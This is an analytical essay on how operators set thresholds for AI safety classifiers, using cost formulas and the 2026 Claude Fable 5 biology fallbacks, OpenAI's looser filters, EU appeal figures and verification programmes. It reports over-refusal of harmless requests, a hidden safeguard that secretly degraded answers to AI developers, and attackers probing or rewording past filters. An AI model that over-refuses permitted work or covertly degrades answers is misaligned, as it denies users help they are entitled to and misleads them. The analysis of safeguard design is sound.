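An operator that knows its error rates still has to decide how many harmless users it will block to stop one more harmful answer. The decision depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Filters for rude comments and for weapon instructions can run the same software but need thresholds thousands of times apart.

### The cost rule

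Let *p* be the probability that a text is harmful, C_FP the cost of a wrongful block (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative). If the operator blocks the text, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) · C_FP, because the block is a mistake only when the text is harmless. If the operator lets the text through, the expected cost is *p* · C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

*p* · C_FN > (1 − *p*) · C_FP

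which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%. The threshold depends only on how many times worse one mistake is than the other, so the operator can measure them in money, complaints or any other unit, as long as it uses the same one for both.

A newspaper might decide that deleting a reader's harmless comment is four times as bad as leaving a rude one up. Its threshold for deletion is then 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%, so a comment that is 60% likely to be rude stays up.

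Suppose a classifier screens for requests for help with a weapon, and a wrongful block costs the user $5 in time and annoyance. Most misses cost nothing, because most people who ask never build anything, but suppose one in 100,000 leads to an attack that does $10 billion of damage. The average miss then costs $100,000, and the threshold is 5 / 100,005, or about 1 in 20,000. On these figures, the operator should block a request even when it is 99.99% sure that the request is harmless.

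The harm attributed to a classifier's failure to block a request should include only what the AI adds. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, mentions Boko Haram members who reportedly asked a chatbot about modifying motorcycles for an attack. He points out that a reputable book on the subject would probably have helped them too. Blocking the answer might therefore have prevented very little harm.

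What happens to flagged users matters as well. Some developers use a fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. If the fallback costs a harmless user *F*, and the weaker model's answer to a harmful request still does damage *H*, the threshold becomes

*F* / (*F* + C_FN − *H*)

With *F* at $1 and *H* at $20,000, this threshold is about 1 in 80,000, a quarter of the one for outright refusal. A milder response therefore justifies flagging more requests, as long as the weaker model is much less useful to an attacker.

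### Bad scores and guessed costs

The rule requires a true probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. Jigsaw calibrated Perspective's scores on a pool of comments that was half toxic, so the scores run too high wherever toxic comments are rarer. If only 4% of a newspaper's comments are toxic and an editor sets the threshold at 0.8, the comments deleted just above that threshold would include about six harmless ones for every toxic one. To delete only comments with at least an 80% chance of being toxic, the editor would need a threshold of about 0.99.

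Nobody can properly check calibration at the threshold for weapons requests. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 20,000 requests just below that threshold are harmful, experts would have to read about 60,000 of them and find none harmful.

The costs are just as uncertain. If one miss in ten million leads to an attack, instead of one in 100,000, the average miss costs $1,000 and the threshold rises to about 1 in 200. Sensible people could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred about the chance of an attack, and their thresholds would then differ by the same factor.

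The rule also treats every request as a separate decision. An attacker who gets blocked can try again, so one block may prevent much less harm than a miss would cause. A chemist's tenth wrongful block in an afternoon may do more damage than the first, because it prompts the chemist to cancel the subscription.

The rule is still useful in reverse, because a threshold shows how many wrongful blocks the operator treats as equal to one miss. An operator that blocks once the true probability of harm reaches 1% sets that number at 99, and it can ask whether it would defend that in public. It can also judge a proposed change without calibrated scores, by reading the texts whose treatment would change. If a lower threshold would flag 10,000 more texts, of which two are harmful, the change is worth making only if one miss is worse than 4,999 wrongful blocks. In practice the operator would read a sample,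 and for rare harms even a large sample might contain no harmful texts.

### Why platforms use two thresholds

Platforms have a third option, which is to ask a person. They typically set a high threshold for removing speech automatically and a low one for sending a post to reviewers. The same arithmetic explains why. Let *R* be the cost of one review, and assume for simplicity that reviewers are always right and that the post does no harm while it waits. A review is cheaper than leaving the post up when *p* · C_FN > *R*, and cheaper than removing it when (1 − *p*) · C_FP > *R*. The platform should therefore ask a reviewer whenever *p* lies between

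*R* / C_FN and 1 − *R* / C_FP

This table applies the formula to the two examples, with a review costing 0.1 units for the comment and $1 for the weapon request.

| | Threshold with no reviewer | Send to a reviewer above | Block automatically above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude comment | 80% | 10% | 97.5% |
| Help with a weapon | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 80% |

The second row shows how much an AI service loses by having to answer at once. If somebody could check each doubtful request for $1, the operator would block automatically only when harm was at least 80% likely. Without that person, it blocks everything above 1 in 20,000, so almost all its wrongful blocks happen because there is nobody to ask. (A biologist who could judge these requests would charge more than $1, but the gap stays wide at any price below $5.)

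An AI developer can partly replace the reviewer with a larger classifier, as in a cascade, or with a fallback, but neither lets the developer find out who is asking or why.

### The safety margin

A safety margin is a band of probably harmless requests that a developer blocks to miss fewer harmful ones. The cost rule justifies this when a miss would be catastrophic, because even a small chance of harm is then too high.

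Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) illustrates the idea with a diagram that sorts biology requests into four groups, from most to least dangerous: clearly harmful requests, dual-use requests (which could serve good or bad purposes), the safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless, and clearly harmless requests. The classifier blocks the first three groups. Anthropic's cyber filter also has a margin, within its category of low-risk dual use.

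A developer can widen the margin by lowering the threshold or by writing a broader constitution. Lowering the threshold is quicker, but it also blocks more of the harmless text that the classifier wrongly scores as suspicious. Writing the constitution lets the developer name the harmless topics that should get through.

Anthropic defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the scope of the policy. This definition counts blocks in the safety margin but not blocks on dual-use requests. If a vaccine company asks how to grow a virus and the classifier blocks the request, the classifier is working as Anthropic designed it. It could therefore have a false positive rate of zero and still block every vaccine developer who asks such a question.

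Anthropic says it can't easily separate these people from attackers because legitimate work can also involve pathogens and toxins. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the scientists behind captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started from toxic components of snake venom. The explanation is convincing, but the block still hinders the vaccine company. An operator that wants to know how many legitimate users its filter blocks has to count those among the "correct" flags too.

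### Claude Fable 5's launch

Anthropic applied a very wide margin when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its earlier biology classifiers had blocked a narrow selection of requests about biological weapons. Anthropic said it no longer trusted that selection because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test on unpublished gene therapy candidates, models of Fable 5's class predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task.

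The company therefore sent almost all biology requests to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model. It said all its safeguards together, including those for cybersecurity and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, were triggered in less than 5% of sessions.

As with the 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers, the average understates how often specialists run into the filter. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

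Users noticed immediately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" went to the weaker model the day after the launch, though it worked normally by the time the article came out. Silicon Canals complained that a model sold as the best available for scientific research couldn't explain what a prion is without a downgrade. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

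*It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. He said the filter fired at the start of essentially every session on his account, including one in which he had typed only "hello". No sensible threshold would flag that word, so the cause looks more like a fault elsewhere in the system than a cautious setting. He also said the switch was silent, although Anthropic had promised to tell users whenever it happened.

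Some of that week's angriest complaints were about a different safeguard, which would secretly give worse answers to people who seemed to be developing rival language models. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic scientist, mocked the safeguard's effect on AI work for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's much-quoted apology for making "the wrong tradeoff" was also about this safeguard, which the company agreed to make visible. Anthropic never apologised in those terms for the biology filter, which it had made broad on purpose.

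The episode does bear on the harm a false positive causes. A researcher who doesn't know about a fallback may rely on a bad answer instead of rephrasing the question or using another product. Secrecy therefore makes each wrongful flag more harmful, so under the cost rule a hidden filter should have a higher threshold than a visible one.

### The August update

On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Over several weeks, its team had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. The team then produced training data from the revised text, retrained the classifier and checked that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

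Anthropic expects most of the benefit to go to students, healthcare workers and people with everyday health questions. Someone who wants to understand a blood test should now get an answer from Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5. Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic didn't say what share of the original fallbacks were about biology, so the size of the cut isn't enough to work out how often Fable 5 users now see a fallback of any kind. A rate of 5% of sessions would fall to about 2.9% if biology accounted for half of the fallbacks, but only to about 4.2% if it accounted for a fifth.

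### Fewer blocks and fewer errors

A filter can reduce its fallbacks by 85% without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because raising its threshold far enough would have the same effect.

Suppose the old filter produced 10,000 biology fallbacks and the new one produces 1,500 on the same traffic, an 85% reduction. If the 8,500 released requests were all about cholesterol, the update would only benefit users. The reduction would also be 85% if five of them came from somebody working on a weapon. At $5 for each wrongful block and $100,000 for each miss, the update would then save users about $42,500 but add $500,000 in expected damage. Even one harmful request would add $100,000, more than twice the savings.

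Anthropic claims that the new classifier is better at distinguishing harmless from dual-use questions. The method makes this believable, since detailed lists of harmless topics helped the 2025 classifiers a great deal. But the August announcement gives no miss rate for either version. "Generally" could mean 99% or 80%, and with missed harm and blocked users weighted as above, that difference matters far more than the 85%.

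The launch announcement included evidence about missed harmful requests only for cybersecurity. Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and one partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks. For biology, the breadth of the filter offered some reassurance in June, because a classifier that blocks nearly everything in a subject has few chances to miss a harmful request. The August version lost much of that protection, so a measured miss rate became more important just as Anthropic was publishing good news about fallbacks. Anthropic's 2025 figures for its chemical-weapons classifiers showed that publishing a miss rate doesn't have to help attackers.

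Later evidence only partly fills the gap. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases, from late 2025 to mid-2026, in which researchers had used Claude for worrying biological work. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, recounts one from May, when a classifier flagged a request for help with a grant application to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. The user was affiliated with a military research institute. The cases support Anthropic's claim that dangerous requests can look like ordinary science, and that some of the people making them are real scientists. But they include only what Anthropic caught, so they can't be used to calculate a miss rate. Anthropic didn't name the scientists, partly because it feared harming legitimate research, which suggests it wasn't certain about all of them.

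The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four chatbots from the outside in spring 2026. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that within 12 hours of testing, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had each supplied information that could help someone plan an attack. The GAO used scenarios of mass casualties and damage to the electricity grid, didn't disclose which chatbot gave which answers, and said that its tests weren't statistically representative. The tests show that misses happen, but they provide little evidence about Fable 5's biology filter. Anthropic replied that the GAO hadn't shown any advantage over an ordinary internet search, which is a fair objection to how much harm is attributed to each miss but doesn't refute the finding that the safeguards failed.

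### Launching broad and narrowing later

Anthropic's main argument for the wide margin is that it would otherwise have held Fable 5 back for weeks or months while improving the filter. Compared with that delay, very few people lost anything. Programmers and lawyers got the new model early, and a biologist's flagged question went to Opus 4.8, which the biologist would have been using anyway.

Critics compare the actual launch with a June launch that used something closer to the August filter. By that comparison, students, patients and doctors lost about two months of better answers. The rewriting took several weeks, so Anthropic could perhaps have done more of it before the launch, though it must have learned what to change from real users' complaints. Whether a narrower filter would have been safe in June depends on how much it would have missed, and Anthropic hasn't published that figure.

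The argument about delay is weakest for professional biologists, whose work the classifier still blocks. Unless they obtain separate access as verified users, their delay has no end date. They may be missing a large speedup. In its launch announcement, Anthropic claims that Mythos 5, the same underlying model without some of the safeguards, helped the company's protein designers do parts of their work around ten times faster.

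If that claim is right and a block turns one day's work back into ten, the block costs $4,500 at $500 a day, instead of $5. With a miss still at $100,000, the threshold rises to about 4%, more than 800 times the earlier one. The fallback model would recover some of the lost time, which would lower the threshold. But help that saves a drug designer nine days might save an attacker nine days too, so the cost of a miss should also rise. A single threshold for the whole public works badly in biology because the most valuable requests are often also the most dangerous.

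Blocks can also hinder defence against disease. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak. If true, this is the best example of the critics' point, because a delay during an outbreak could lead to deaths. But the article covers the incident in half a sentence, without naming the model or saying who reported the block, though much of the article relies on a Wall Street Journal investigation.

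The incident probably didn't involve Fable 5, because the cruise ship outbreak that Stobbe (2026) covered in *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say* occurred in early May, a month before the launch. It's also unclear how CDC staff were using Claude, since their parent department told employees to stop, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting*. Such a block is still plausible. In an online discussion from May, *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, one user says an earlier Claude model answered general questions about the virus but stopped when asked about developing a vaccine. If the CDC account is accurate, even the older, narrower filter hindered defensive work, and Anthropic can't attribute that to a temporary margin.

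### OpenAI and the opposite risk

OpenAI seems to have given more weight to avoiding wrongful blocks. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting, says executives told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. In summer 2025 the company internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk because it might help people with little education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release. Hundreds of users reportedly asked how to make poisons or biological weapons, and some received step-by-step instructions that a high-school biology student could follow.

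OpenAI said that most of the requests concerned poisons. Pearl adds that biology and terrorism experts later judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", and that OpenAI banned the users but didn't notify the authorities. The company says it notifies them when it sees a credible real-world danger.

These reports rely largely on unnamed sources, and "hundreds" refers to everyone who asked, whether or not they got a usable answer. The reports also don't show whether a stricter threshold would have stopped the answers. Still, they describe the downside of OpenAI's choice, just as the complaints about Fable 5 describe the downside of Anthropic's. Neither company has published both error rates for biology in live traffic, so an outsider can't tell which came closer to the right balance.

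OpenAI has since moved towards caution. According to IBTimes UK, it gave GPT-6 Astra the requests behind 325 of the GAO's responses, and the newer model generally refused more of them. Nobody outside the company has verified this. In SecureBio's test of the biology safeguards, Astra's refusal rate was 16.7 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's for harmful requests and 3.7 points higher for harmless ones.

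Whether that was a good trade depends on the base rate. The change adds about 220 wrongful refusals for every miss it prevents if one biology request in 1,000 is harmful, and about 22,000 if only one in 100,000 is. If a wrongful refusal costs $5 and a miss costs $100,000, the stricter model would be an easy choice at the first rate and slightly too strict at the second. SecureBio's harmless requests may have been harder than ordinary ones, which would make both refusal estimates too high.

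## Handling flagged requests and correcting mistakes

A filter will flag some harmless requests whatever threshold its operator picks. A flag can lead to a refusal, a fallback, a later review by a person, or action against the user's account. Mistakes are discovered differently in each case.

| What follows the flag | How a mistake comes to light | What can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The user complains, or the operator samples blocked requests | Another attempt or, later, a better classifier |
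| Visible fallback | The user sees a notice and reports it | Rewording, switching back or, later, a better classifier |
| Hidden fallback | Only if the operator checks its own records | A better classifier, too late for the first user |
| Human review afterwards | The reviewer disagrees with the flag | Clearing the flag, too late for the original answer |
| Warning or ban | The user appeals | Withdrawing the warning or restoring the account |

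An appeal that takes a month can still help a banned user, because the ban is still in place. But someone who asks about a drug interaction wants the answer now, and few people would wait a day for a ruling on one refused question. The useful repairs for refusals and fallbacks are a quick second attempt and a better classifier, like the one Anthropic used to cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks in August.

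### Notice, complaint and outside review on platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives platform users the right to an explanation of a moderation decision and two ways to challenge it. Article 17, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when a service removes, hides or demotes something a user posted. Article 20 lets the user complain to the platform for free for at least six months after the decision, and the platform can't leave the complaint to software alone. Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to an independent body. Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's sleeping giant is waking up* counts nine such bodies. Their decisions aren't binding, but platforms must deal with them in good faith.

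According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, which reversed 30% of them. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up platform reports for the second half of 2025 and found that the platforms had reversed 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. TikTok reversed 46.2%, Snapchat 11.8% and YouTube 9.6%. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but didn't disclose how it decided them.

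The companies reported these totals themselves, and Trujillo and colleagues found faults in the reporting of all eight platforms they studied. The European Commission lists newer reports that some companies published in August 2026. Reversal rates cover only the decisions people chose to appeal, so they aren't error rates. But the figures do show that platforms can correct millions of decisions in half a year.

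Complaint systems also attract abuse. Maynard reports that YouTube issued about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in a period when it decided about 7 million complaints. Some of these users were no doubt wasting YouTube's time, but YouTube itself judged which challenges to its decisions were abusive.

About one dispute reaches an outside body for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decide. Of the 7,770 disputes these bodies decided in the same half-year, 85.5% went against the platform. Maynard suggests that the cases may have been stronger or platforms may judge themselves too kindly. Another likely reason is that platforms often don't send the evidence.

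Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body, examined the content in 2,907 cases between April 2025 and March 2026 and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of them, or 59% (*Transparency Report*, 2026). In another 7,378 cases it never received the content, so it decided for the user by default. If the defaults count as defeats, platforms lost 88% of all cases. Much of the 85.5% may therefore reflect missing content rather than bad moderation.

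Winning a dispute doesn't always change anything for the user. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports how often platforms ended up handling content as User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, had recommended. TikTok did so almost 90% of the time and Meta about 13%. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that its decisions deserve more attention. The process is also slow, taking 65 days on average at Appeals Centre Europe.

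Suspended accounts are the hardest cases to review. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but could review fewer than 150, because platforms usually didn't supply the last post that broke the rules. It overturned 35% of the suspensions it reviewed. An outside body reviewing bans from a chatbot would need the user's conversations, which are often more private than posts.

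### What users of AI services get

Most of these rights probably don't apply to an ordinary blocked request. The Act (Council of the European Union, 2022) defines an online platform as a service that stores information and disseminates it to the public, meaning "a potentially unlimited number of third parties", whereas a private answer reaches one person. In its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic accepts that some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the Act but adds that the reporting templates don't always suit such a service. Where the Act doesn't apply, the company largely decides what a blocked user gets.

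Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that when a request is flagged, the app announces the switch to a weaker model, labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it, and stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Users can turn this fallback off, in which case the conversation pauses after a flag. Anthropic uses reports sent through a feedback button to improve the classifiers but doesn't promise to rule on individual blocks.

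When a classifier blocks a request, developers who use the model through the API get a reason code that identifies the classifier's category, according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*. The code helps them distinguish a cybersecurity flag from a biology flag, but it is much less than a statement of reasons because it doesn't identify the passage that triggered the flag.

The flagged passage may not be in the user's message, because Fable 5's classifiers also check the assistant's memory, connected files and search results. This might explain why Mike Famulare, the disease modeller at the Gates Foundation, got a flag after typing only "hello", if the material Claude read already included something about pathogens. In such a case, rewording the message wouldn't help, and the user would have little idea what to change.

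The notice can also fail to reach the user. In *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, a user of the code editor Cursor suspected that a weaker model was answering some requests. A reply from the company confirmed that the editor had no separate indicator and still displayed "Fable 5" after a switch. An operator that sells access through other companies' products should probably require those companies to pass the notice on.

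A private exchange with an AI model also has no audience to report harmful content that a classifier misses. On platforms, complaints about potentially harmful posts left online made up 39% of Appeals Centre Europe's eligible disputes, and it sided with the complainant in 63% of such complaints it could review.

Wrongful blocks are easy to overlook too, because users can rephrase the request or go to a competitor without complaining. If a reworded request gets through, the operator's records look the same whether a chemist explained an innocent purpose or an attacker found wording that the filter missed. An operator should have people read a sample of blocked requests and their rewordings. Otherwise it may mistake a successful evasion for a corrected false positive, or train its next classifier to block the chemist again.

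### Appeals against bans

Action against accounts comes closest to the platform model. OpenAI puts an appeal link in its warning emails and has a form for people who can't find the email. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* offers a form for banned users and an email address for users who have been warned. It also says that replies are taking longer than usual.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 10.6% of the appeals. In the previous half-year, according to Anthropic, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or 3.3%. The rate may have risen because more bans were mistaken, because reviewers were more lenient, or for another reason, and it isn't possible to tell which from the totals.

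The success rate for appeals to Anthropic is close to YouTube's 9.6%, but YouTube's figure covers complaints of every kind, while Anthropic's covers only account bans. Anthropic also bans people for reasons unrelated to a classifier reading their conversations, such as opening an account from an unsupported country. There were about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans, so most banned users apparently never asked for a review. Many may have known they had broken the rules, and others may have opened another account.

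### The hidden safeguard of June 2026

Fable 5's system card, the technical document released with the model, described a safeguard that secretly worsened the answers Claude gave some AI developers. It covered "requests targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on building the most advanced language models. Researchers objected strongly. An engineer who followed Claude's advice and had a training run fail couldn't tell an honest mistake from deliberately poor help.

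Anthropic reversed the decision within two days. It apologized and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did in biology and cybersecurity (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

Anthropic also said it had hidden the safeguard so that it could launch quickly "with very few false positives". It explained that people can probe a visible filter, so making one robust takes time, while a hidden filter can have a narrower target. Notices do let an attacker learn after every attempt whether the filter detected it, and keep trying until the notices stop. To withstand this, the developer may need a wider safety margin, which blocks more honest users.

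But the two kinds of false positive don't cost the same. Suppose a visible filter makes *k* times as many mistakes as a hidden one. If a visible mistake costs an honest user *V* and a hidden one costs *H*, honest users as a group are better off with the visible filter as long as

*k* < *H* / *V*

If a notice causes $1 of annoyance and a secretly degraded answer wastes a day of engineering worth $500, the visible filter could make almost 500 times as many mistakes and still leave honest users better off. This leaves out any harm from successful probing of the filter, which could outweigh the users' losses if the filter guarded against a catastrophe.

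Anthropic had a weak case for hiding its filter on requests about building language models. Its biology and cybersecurity fallbacks were already visible, even though probing in those subjects could lead to weapons or attacks on infrastructure. The more convincing explanation is that a hidden filter was quicker to finish before the launch.

Hiding the filter also made the claim of "very few false positives" almost impossible for outsiders to check. A user who got a bad answer had no reason to report it as a filter error. Anthropic could still have sampled its own flags, but it would have lost users' corrections.

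Anthropic has since also tried to discourage probing by charging customers for some requests that the classifiers block before Claude has written anything, in biology, model development and distillation (using a model's answers to copy its abilities). Anthropic says it charges in these categories to disrupt coordinated attacks, and that they had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. The visible filter for model development therefore seems to have avoided the many mistakes that Anthropic's argument might have led people to expect. This evidence is weak because the company gives no rates, and the lowest could still be high. Honest customers also pay when the filter blocks their requests by mistake.

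Platforms also have a hidden safeguard, the "shadow ban", in which a platform shows a user's posts to fewer people without telling the user. A platform could defend this with the same argument about probing. EU law nevertheless treats demotion like removal, so the platform must give reasons and users can challenge the decision.

Willison welcomed the visible fallback but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. A notice can't resolve this objection. Appeals and feedback help when a classifier misapplies a rule, but Willison objected to the rule itself.

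### Independent tests of Fable 5

Fallbacks also made Fable 5 hard to evaluate, because testers couldn't always be sure which model had answered. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, flagged requests went to Opus 4.8 automatically, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. Through the API, the same flag produced a refusal unless the tester had turned on the fallback. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how four testing organisations dealt with this.

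Artificial Analysis included the fallback answers in its scores. Its index therefore measured a blend of two models, which came first with 64.9 points.

Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included fallback answers from Opus 4.8 and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5's score on the overall index barely changed, from 75.14% with fallback answers to 74.92% without them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered almost 38% of the questions, and anyone who read only the higher score would have credited those answers to Fable 5.

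Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, reported a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on those in which Opus 4.8 took over. The combined score was 22.0%, behind GPT-5.5 at 24.0%. Agents' Last Exam also reported refusals on about 35% of tasks, but the three pass rates fit takeovers on about 15%, so it may have counted refusals and takeovers differently.

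ARC Prize, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation on Fable 5 because of the record-keeping around the filter rather than a flagged request. Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, and ARC Prize didn't want to hand over its private questions.

A customer choosing a product needs the score with fallbacks, if they will have fallbacks turned on. A researcher studying the model's abilities needs the answers that Fable 5 wrote itself, but these underrepresent biology and cybersecurity, so they aren't a fair sample. Testers should report the scores with and without fallbacks and the share of flagged tasks. They should also give the test date, because the August update to the biology classifier may already have made June's science results obsolete. If Anthropic had used hidden degradation in these subjects too, outsiders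 couldn't have separated the affected answers from the rest, because no log entry would have marked them.

### Exemptions for verified professionals

No matter how good the classifier is, it will wrongly block some requests because the text doesn't show who is asking. An exemption for verified professionals supplies that information. Suppose one in 2,000 requests for a certain kind of security help is harmful, and the operator blocks any kind of request where the chance of harm is above one in 20,000, the threshold in the earlier weapons example. The operator would then block these requests from the general public. If verified professionals are 100 times less likely to misuse the answer, the chance of harm falls to one in 200,000, and the operator can allow the same requests from them.

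Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, expanded in October 2026, gives approved security professionals access to the company's strongest models with fewer blocks, at one of three levels: Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Applicants must identify themselves and their organisation, describe their work and confirm that they have certain security controls. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. Individuals can get only Defense access, and the US government helps review applications for Specialized access.

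The security controls matter because a thief who takes over a verified account also gets its exemption. By 15 December 2026, Defense users must adopt a stronger login method and stop using API keys, which until then expire every seven days. By default, they must also let Anthropic keep their data and have people review automated safety flags. A security team may find retention and review harder to accept than the wait, since its conversations could describe unrepaired flaws in its own systems. Some organisations already exempt from data retention can stay exempt.

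Verification also moves some mistakes from the classifier to the review of applications. Anthropic may turn down organisations whose identity it can't confirm, those that a government might force to share their access, and those that work mainly for the military, intelligence agencies or police. It can also narrow or withdraw access later. A legitimate team that is turned down goes without the access it applied for, which is a much greater loss than one blocked answer.

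A consultant who tests a hospital's network may need more than ordinary access, which covers only an organisation's own code and systems. Work for a client requires a separate application as a "managed service". The consultant can then deliver a report or repaired code, but the hospital's staff can't use the model through that service. Anthropic says it is investing significantly in a responsible way to give biologists access to its most advanced models, but it hasn't yet announced who will be eligible or how to apply.

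An exemption mostly helps people whom the filter blocks often. If applying for one costs $1,000 in staff time and each block costs $5, the application pays off after 200 blocks. A security company might be blocked that many times in a few weeks, but a web developer who is blocked twice a year never would be. The developer will still be blocked by mistake, although each mistake looks trivial in the operator's figures.

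techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) gives one such developer's side. The engineer had asked Claude Code to look for security problems in his own product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line repair, and then a safeguard stopped the work. He objected to the wait, the identity check and the data retention, and eventually fixed the flaw with an open-weight model instead. His is a single, very angry account, so it can't show how often this happens. If it is accurate, though, the block was a mistake even under Anthropic's own rules, which allow everyone to find flaws in their own code and patch known ones.

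## Checking coverage: languages, formats, long tasks and agents

An exemption helps a security professional whose job explains the request, but it doesn't help people who run into more errors because of the language they write in or the product they use. A classifier may do well on English chat but badly on Tamil chat, photographs or an AI agent's commands. The operator has to look for these gaps because they may not show up in overall error rates.

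### Testing each kind of traffic

A basic coverage check has four steps:

1. List the kinds of traffic the service handles. The list should cover languages and dialects, formats (such as text, code and images), tasks (single questions, long projects, agent actions) and every model the company offers, including old ones.
2. Collect harmful and harmless examples of each kind, preferably from people who use that language or product. Translated examples are cheaper, but they often lack the slang and spelling of real messages.
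3. Run the classifier at the threshold used in service, and record recall and the false positive rate for each kind separately.
4. Compare each result with a minimum chosen in advance. If one kind of traffic fails, retrain the classifier, give that traffic its own threshold, or withhold the feature until it passes.

This invented example shows why a single average won't do:

| Language | Harmful requests | Flagged | Recall |
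|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,000 | 8,550 | 95% |
| Spanish | 800 | 720 | 90% |
| Tamil | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,330 | 93.3% |

If the classifier missed every harmful request in Tamil, its overall recall would still be 92.7%. An average weighted by traffic is a fair estimate of how much harm gets through when users aren't looking for gaps in coverage. But a person who wants help with a weapon can choose which language to ask in, so for severe dangers the lowest recall for any language matters more than the average.

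Averaging different measures can be just as misleading. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested filters for robots and ranked them by the mean of five scores for protection, usefulness and speed. The top-ranked filter did not intervene in 40% of attacks. The filter that stopped the most attacks came last because it was slow and blocked nearly everything else too.

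Testing each combination of language, format and policy area separately takes many examples. By the rule of thumb for error rates, a classifier that catches all 60 harmful examples in a test has a miss rate below 5%. A service with 12 languages, three formats and four policy areas has 144 combinations, so it would need 8,640 harmful examples. Few operators will collect that many. A reasonable compromise is to test every language and every format at least once, and to test combinations only where a miss would do the most damage.

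### Languages and dialects

Platform classifiers have long made more mistakes about some groups than others, partly because of the labels they are trained on. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that labellers of widely used tweet collections had marked tweets in African American English as offensive more often than other tweets. Classifiers trained on those labels learned the same association and were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the team told them which dialect it was probably in.

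An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this problem. If the same people label the training set and the test set, a classifier that copies their mistakes gets a high score. The operator needs labels from people who know the dialect, and it should compare false positive rates across groups.

Platforms have also missed most harmful content of some kinds. An internal Facebook document from 2021, later disclosed by former employee Frances Haugen, estimated that the company acted on as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech. At the time, Facebook was publicly reporting a proactive rate of about 97%. The company replied that prevalence was the better measure, and put it at about 0.05% of views. All three figures could be true at once, but none of them measures how well the filter works in a particular language.

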